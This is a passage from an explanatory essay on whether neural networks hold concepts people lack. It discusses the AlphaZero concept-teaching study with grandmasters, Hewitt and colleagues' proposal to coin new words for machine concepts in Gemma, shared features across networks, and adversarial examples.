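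v · (activations in the preferred line) ≥ v · (activations in the rejected line)

at every step. Suppose a layer has only three activations, which are 5, 2 and 1 at some point in the preferred line and 3, 2 and 4 in the rejected one. The list (1, 0, 0) satisfies the condition, since it gives 5 for the preferred line and 3 for the other. Many other lists would too, so Schut and colleagues compared each preferred line with several rejected ones at many steps. For plans that work by preventing something, they reversed the inequality.

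The researchers began with positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, because a concept that appears only late in training is more likely to be advanced. This produced many candidate concepts, but a lot of them were already known to players or fitted only a single position, so the candidates had to pass two tests.

Schut and colleagues first tested whether another program could learn the concept. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 percent of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. It improved more than it did after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games, so it had learned something specific. This test removed 97.6 percent of the candidate concepts.

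The second test was for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's own games through the network and recorded the activations. In one late layer, the activations from the human games varied in 7,857 independent directions, and those from AlphaZero's games in 8,269. A concept passed if combinations of AlphaZero's directions reproduced its vector v more accurately than combinations of the same number of human directions, whatever that number was. This removed 27.1 percent of the concepts that had passed the first test. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both tests.

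The novelty test shows that a pattern is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games. This doesn't establish that humans lack the concept, because a grandmaster may understand an idea but seldom get the chance to use it.

All four grandmasters were current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve four puzzles on each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated or described any concept in words. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

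| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they improved from 13 of 52 puzzles (25 percent) to 24 of 51 (47 percent). Their results rose for eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster made a natural developing move, bishop to e3. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, provoking Black to advance a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The detour mattered a few moves later, when AlphaZero gave up its queen, which players value at nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six together. White stood better after this sacrifice because the pawn's move to h6 had exposed Black's king; otherwise the sacrifice would have lost. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles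 beforehand and two of four afterwards.

Players already knew each ingredient of this plan, including the idea of provoking a weakness. According to Schut and colleagues, only the combination was new, and it goes against the usual advice about the value of pieces. One grandmaster called such a move useful but "not natural". The concept was therefore unfamiliar but hardly alien, like AlphaGo's surprising move in Seoul.

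### What four grandmasters can show

Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept. They report that the average gain per concept was statistically significant, but a simpler count gives weaker evidence. Ten of the thirteen results changed, and if each change was equally likely to be up or down, eight or more would have gone up about 5 percent of the time. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier, although the researchers divided the puzzles at random.

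A bigger problem is that Schut and colleagues used unrelated AlphaZero puzzles as a comparison for the computer student but not for the grandmasters. The grandmasters may therefore have learned only to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with players who already look for such moves routinely.

Even if the grandmasters did learn the concepts, they learned to find moves, and nobody has stated clearly what the concepts are. Schut and colleagues describe one as, roughly, manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, but warn that any such label oversimplifies. They also admit that it isn't obvious what the puzzles for a single concept have in common. The grandmasters may have learned the concepts the way a person learns to recognise a friend's handwriting without being able to say what is distinctive about it. Being able to find the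 moves falls short of knowing the algorithm the network used to produce them.

The study's conclusion is also limited because its tests removed almost every concept that a simpler version of AlphaZero couldn't learn quickly from examples, and those concepts may be the hardest for people too. The study suggests that people can learn some concepts they lack, but it can't show how common concepts that people can't learn are.

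These results still count against the claim that the only obstacle is the amount of arithmetic. A chess puzzle fits on one page, and the grandmasters had plenty of time to think, yet before the lessons they missed AlphaZero's move in three quarters of the puzzles. This may be partly because AlphaZero can calculate more continuations, but the grandmasters did better after the lessons without calculating any faster.

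### New words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues taught concepts with examples, so they did not have to describe them. A large language model has far too many concepts to teach each one this way, so people would need some way to talk about them. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people should invent new words for machine concepts and for human concepts they want to convey to machines.

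Describing a network's concepts in familiar words can mislead. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI found a neuron whose activation tracked quite well whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". The name suggests that the neuron represents what people mean by sentiment. Hewitt and colleagues would give its concept a separate label, to remind researchers that it probably differs from the human concept in ways they haven't yet discovered.

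A good new word also leaves out the right amount of detail. A word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table would rarely be useful, while "thing" conveys almost nothing because it applies to everything. Hewitt and colleagues think that a full record of a network's arithmetic is too detailed, like the word for the chairs, and that a list of its test scores is too vague, like "thing".

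They tried the idea on Gemma, a language model from Google. They added a new word to the model's vocabulary and trained only the list of numbers that represents it. Each training example was a request containing the new word, with a preferred answer and a rejected one. Training gave the word whatever meaning made the model more likely to produce the preferred answers.

Two of their three experiments used new words to convey human concepts to the model. One word replaced "ensure" in instructions such as "ensure that the response is at least 600 words". The unmodified model never met the length requirements in the test, but with the new word it often did. Another word stood for variety. Without it, Gemma nearly always chose 5 or 7 when asked to guess a whole number from 1 to 9, so 100 guesses had only about a 20 percent chance of including a randomly chosen target, compared with 69 percent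 for ten random guesses. With the word, its guesses were much more varied.

Only the third experiment tried to convey a concept from the machine to people. Gemma scored several of its own answers to each request, and the researchers trained a word on the difference between the best and the worst. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "good" in this sense, the model produced an effusive one. When they asked for the opposite, it refused and said that it couldn't provide unsafe recipes, because Gemma often gave refusals its lowest scores. On average, it rated the "good" answers 3.8 out of 5 and the opposite ones 3.2.

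This result is modest because the new word lets people refer to something in the model but doesn't explain what it is. The researchers learned about the refusals by reading the answers and the scores, then described what they found in ordinary English. They did not test whether anyone else could learn the word's meaning. Hewitt and colleagues accept that people can name a concept without understanding it, and that they can learn only concepts close enough to those they already have.

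The obvious objection is that new words are only a convenience, since a doctor can describe a new disease with old ones. Hewitt and colleagues largely agree that existing words may be able to describe any concept, but they expect some descriptions to be very long. Someone who had to describe a house every time instead of saying "house" would find it hard to communicate, and could not form words like "houseboat" and "courthouse".

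That reply partly supports the claim that the only obstacle is volume. If familiar words can describe every machine concept at sufficient length, no concept is alien to humans, and new vocabulary only shortens the descriptions. But this is the length of a concept's definition, not of the network's arithmetic, and someone still has to discover the definition.

Some newer tools are also biased towards concepts that already have names. The Jacobian lens, for example, labels patterns of activations with existing words, so it is poorly suited to finding concepts that have no word.

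### Features that different networks share

If networks with different designs and random starting values arrive at the same features, those features probably reflect something about the task or the world. People deal with the same world, so they might have the same concepts. Hewitt and colleagues reject the related view that models will come to share human concepts as they grow larger. They argue that a machine that becomes better than people at a task is likely to move away from human concepts again.

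Separately trained networks resemble one another in some ways, including the circles in modular-addition networks and the waves in language models' number representations. In 2020, Olah and others reported that several image-recognition networks with different designs contain neurons that detect curves. Single neurons in language models match less often. Gurnee and others compared GPT-2 models trained from five different random starting points and reported in 2024 that only 1 to 5 percent of neurons consistently responded to the same inputs as neurons in the other models. Features may match better than single neurons do, because they are often spread over many neurons.

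AlphaZero provides more direct evidence that networks can share concepts with people. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, a 2022 study, reports that researchers could accurately predict many human chess concepts from the network's activations. A method that did not start from human labels also found several patterns that people could interpret. AlphaZero was trained without human games, so it can't have copied these concepts from human players.

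Being able to predict a concept from a network's activations shows that the activations contain information about the concept, but it doesn't prove that the network uses that information. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt a stricter standard, which also requires that removing the information makes the network worse at its task, and that inserting it into a run where the concept is absent makes the network respond as if the concept were present.

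Networks may also lack concepts that people consider basic, as Kvinge and colleagues' unsuccessful search for the identity element suggests.

### Patterns that people cannot see

Image classifiers provide the best-known evidence of concepts that people lack. Researchers can make a network classify a photograph of a dog as a cat by changing every pixel very slightly, even though people see no difference between the two pictures. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list these altered pictures, called adversarial examples, among the signs that networks rely on concepts that are not obvious to people. One of the papers they cite, *Adversarial examples are not bugs, they are features* by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), tested this idea.

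Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs in this way and labelled each one with the network's wrong answer, so that a picture of a dog carried the label "cat". To a person, the whole collection looked mislabelled. They then trained a new network on it, and that network did far better than chance on ordinary photographs with correct labels. The only useful information about cats in its training pictures was in the slight changes, so these must contain patterns that real photographs of cats also contain.

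The second network learned these patterns from changes the researchers had designed for the first. Networks can therefore share features that people don't have, so finding the same feature in many networks doesn't show that it is a human concept.

People may still be able to understand a pattern they can't see. For example, they can't see the ultraviolet markings that guide bees on many flowers, but they can photograph them with a suitable camera and learn what they do. The patterns in the altered photographs could be similar. One might be a regularity in fine texture that would be clear in a graph. But the patterns could also be combinations of thousands of pixels with no description shorter than a list of weights, in which case the amount of detail would again be an obstacle to understanding them.

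Hewitt and colleagues are more pessimistic. They expect adversarial examples to persist and people to remain unable to reason about them. They add that a single meaningless word in a prompt can drastically change a language model's answer. But they present no experiment showing that people couldn't learn to predict such effects. The altered photographs don't show it either, since Ilyas and colleagues tested whether networks, not people, could learn the patterns.

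The three kinds of concept are even harder to tell apart in language models. Some of the activity behind the error nodes in Claude 3.5 Haiku's graphs may represent alien concepts, or familiar ones that the transcoder failed to separate. Researchers must isolate a concept well enough to choose examples of it before they can teach it to people.
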